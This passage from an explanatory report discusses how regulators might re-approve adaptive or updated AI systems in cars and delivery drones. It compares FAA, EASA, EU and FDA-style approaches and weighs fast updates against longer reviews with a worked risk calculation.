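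A carmaker could write a similar plan for the flooded-road monitor described earlier. It might plan to retrain the water detector every month and use each new version only if it stays within the limits on misses and false alarms. The plan would be less useful for unexpected problems such as a rolling police roadblock.

### A drone that adjusts to wind

Suppose a delivery drone's controller describes the force of the wind with three coefficients. It updates them 50 times a second, using features that engineers trained and fixed before the flight, and resets them after landing.

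The FAA classifies an algorithm by whether it is under the designer's direct control or adapts in its operating environment. This drone's behaviour depends on what it measured a moment ago, which suggests that it adapts. One can argue that it does not learn in the regulatory sense, because its update rule never changes and the same sensor readings always produce the same coefficients. Ordinary autopilots also build up a correction for steady wind, and nobody treats each correction as a new version of the software. But the crash of the X-15-3 is a reason for caution, because its adaptive controller also followed a fixed rule.

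| Rule | Likely treatment of the coefficients | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Part of a fixed control law, or learning AI | Nobody has said where ordinary adaptive control ends and learning begins |
| EASA guidance | The trained features fit, because they are frozen | Updates in flight, and a drone that acts without a person |
| EU AI Act | Not a substantial modification if the documentation states the range | This exemption does not apply directly to aircraft |
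| EU Machinery Regulation | Acceptable within limits from the risk assessment | It mostly excludes aircraft; a warehouse robot that estimates its load would be a closer fit |
| UN Regulation 156, for a car that estimates its grip | No update, because the car receives no package | Whether a much larger model could change itself in the same way |
| A plan like the FDA's | Approved in advance as an automatic, local change | No aviation rule provides for such a plan |

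These questions do not apply to many small drones because they need no airworthiness certificate. In the EU, for example, low-risk flights need no permission, and permission for riskier ones usually depends on an assessment of the whole operation. The authority may then ask what happens if the drone goes out of control above a street, without examining the coefficients.

The developer could still write the kind of plan that the FDA approves. The plan might limit each coefficient to between −6 and 6 newtons and each update to 0.5 newtons, and justify that range with a stability proof and test flights at its limits. If a coefficient stayed at its limit for two seconds, the drone would switch to a simpler controller and land. The drone could also record every coefficient for investigators. At four bytes each, the coefficients from a 20-minute flight would take up only 720 kilobytes.

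Small design differences would change the answer. If the drone kept its coefficients after landing, a bad estimate from one flight could affect the start of the next, so the tests would have to cover those starting values. If the company retrained the features on data from its whole fleet, the new software version would need fresh assurance under the FAA's approach.

### How strict re-approval should be

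The case for requiring approval of every new version is that test results for the old one may no longer hold for the model or its monitor. Companies also have a commercial interest in releasing quickly, and Waymo's own tests of its work-zone software did not prevent a second round of incidents.

However, a car with a known fault remains dangerous while its manufacturer waits for approval. In the previous section's example, a fleet of 1,000 cars causes about five harmful events a week. Suppose an update has a 95% chance of halving that number and a 5% chance of raising it tenfold. During each week of review, the fleet then causes an average of 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.4 harmful events that a good update would have prevented. If the company would need a week to notice and withdraw a bad update, a review that catches every bad update prevents an average of 0.05 × 45 = 2.3 events, so it is worthwhile only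 if it takes less than about a week. If a bad update would go unnoticed for ten weeks, the review prevents ten times as many events and is worthwhile even if it takes nine weeks.

How long a review should take depends partly on how well the company can detect a bad release. This favours faster approval for companies that monitor their systems well in service, as long as the regulator can check the data independently. It also favours longer reviews where harm is rare but severe, because a bad update may run for months before anyone notices.

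Regulators can also treat changes that restrict a system differently from changes that let it do more. Waymo's same-day limits on where its cars could drive after the San Antonio flood were a restriction. Lowering a speed limit or closing a flood-prone road usually needs little new evidence about the model, although a fleet that stops abruptly can block ambulances. An advance plan could permit such restrictions immediately and require a full review before the cars return to those roads.
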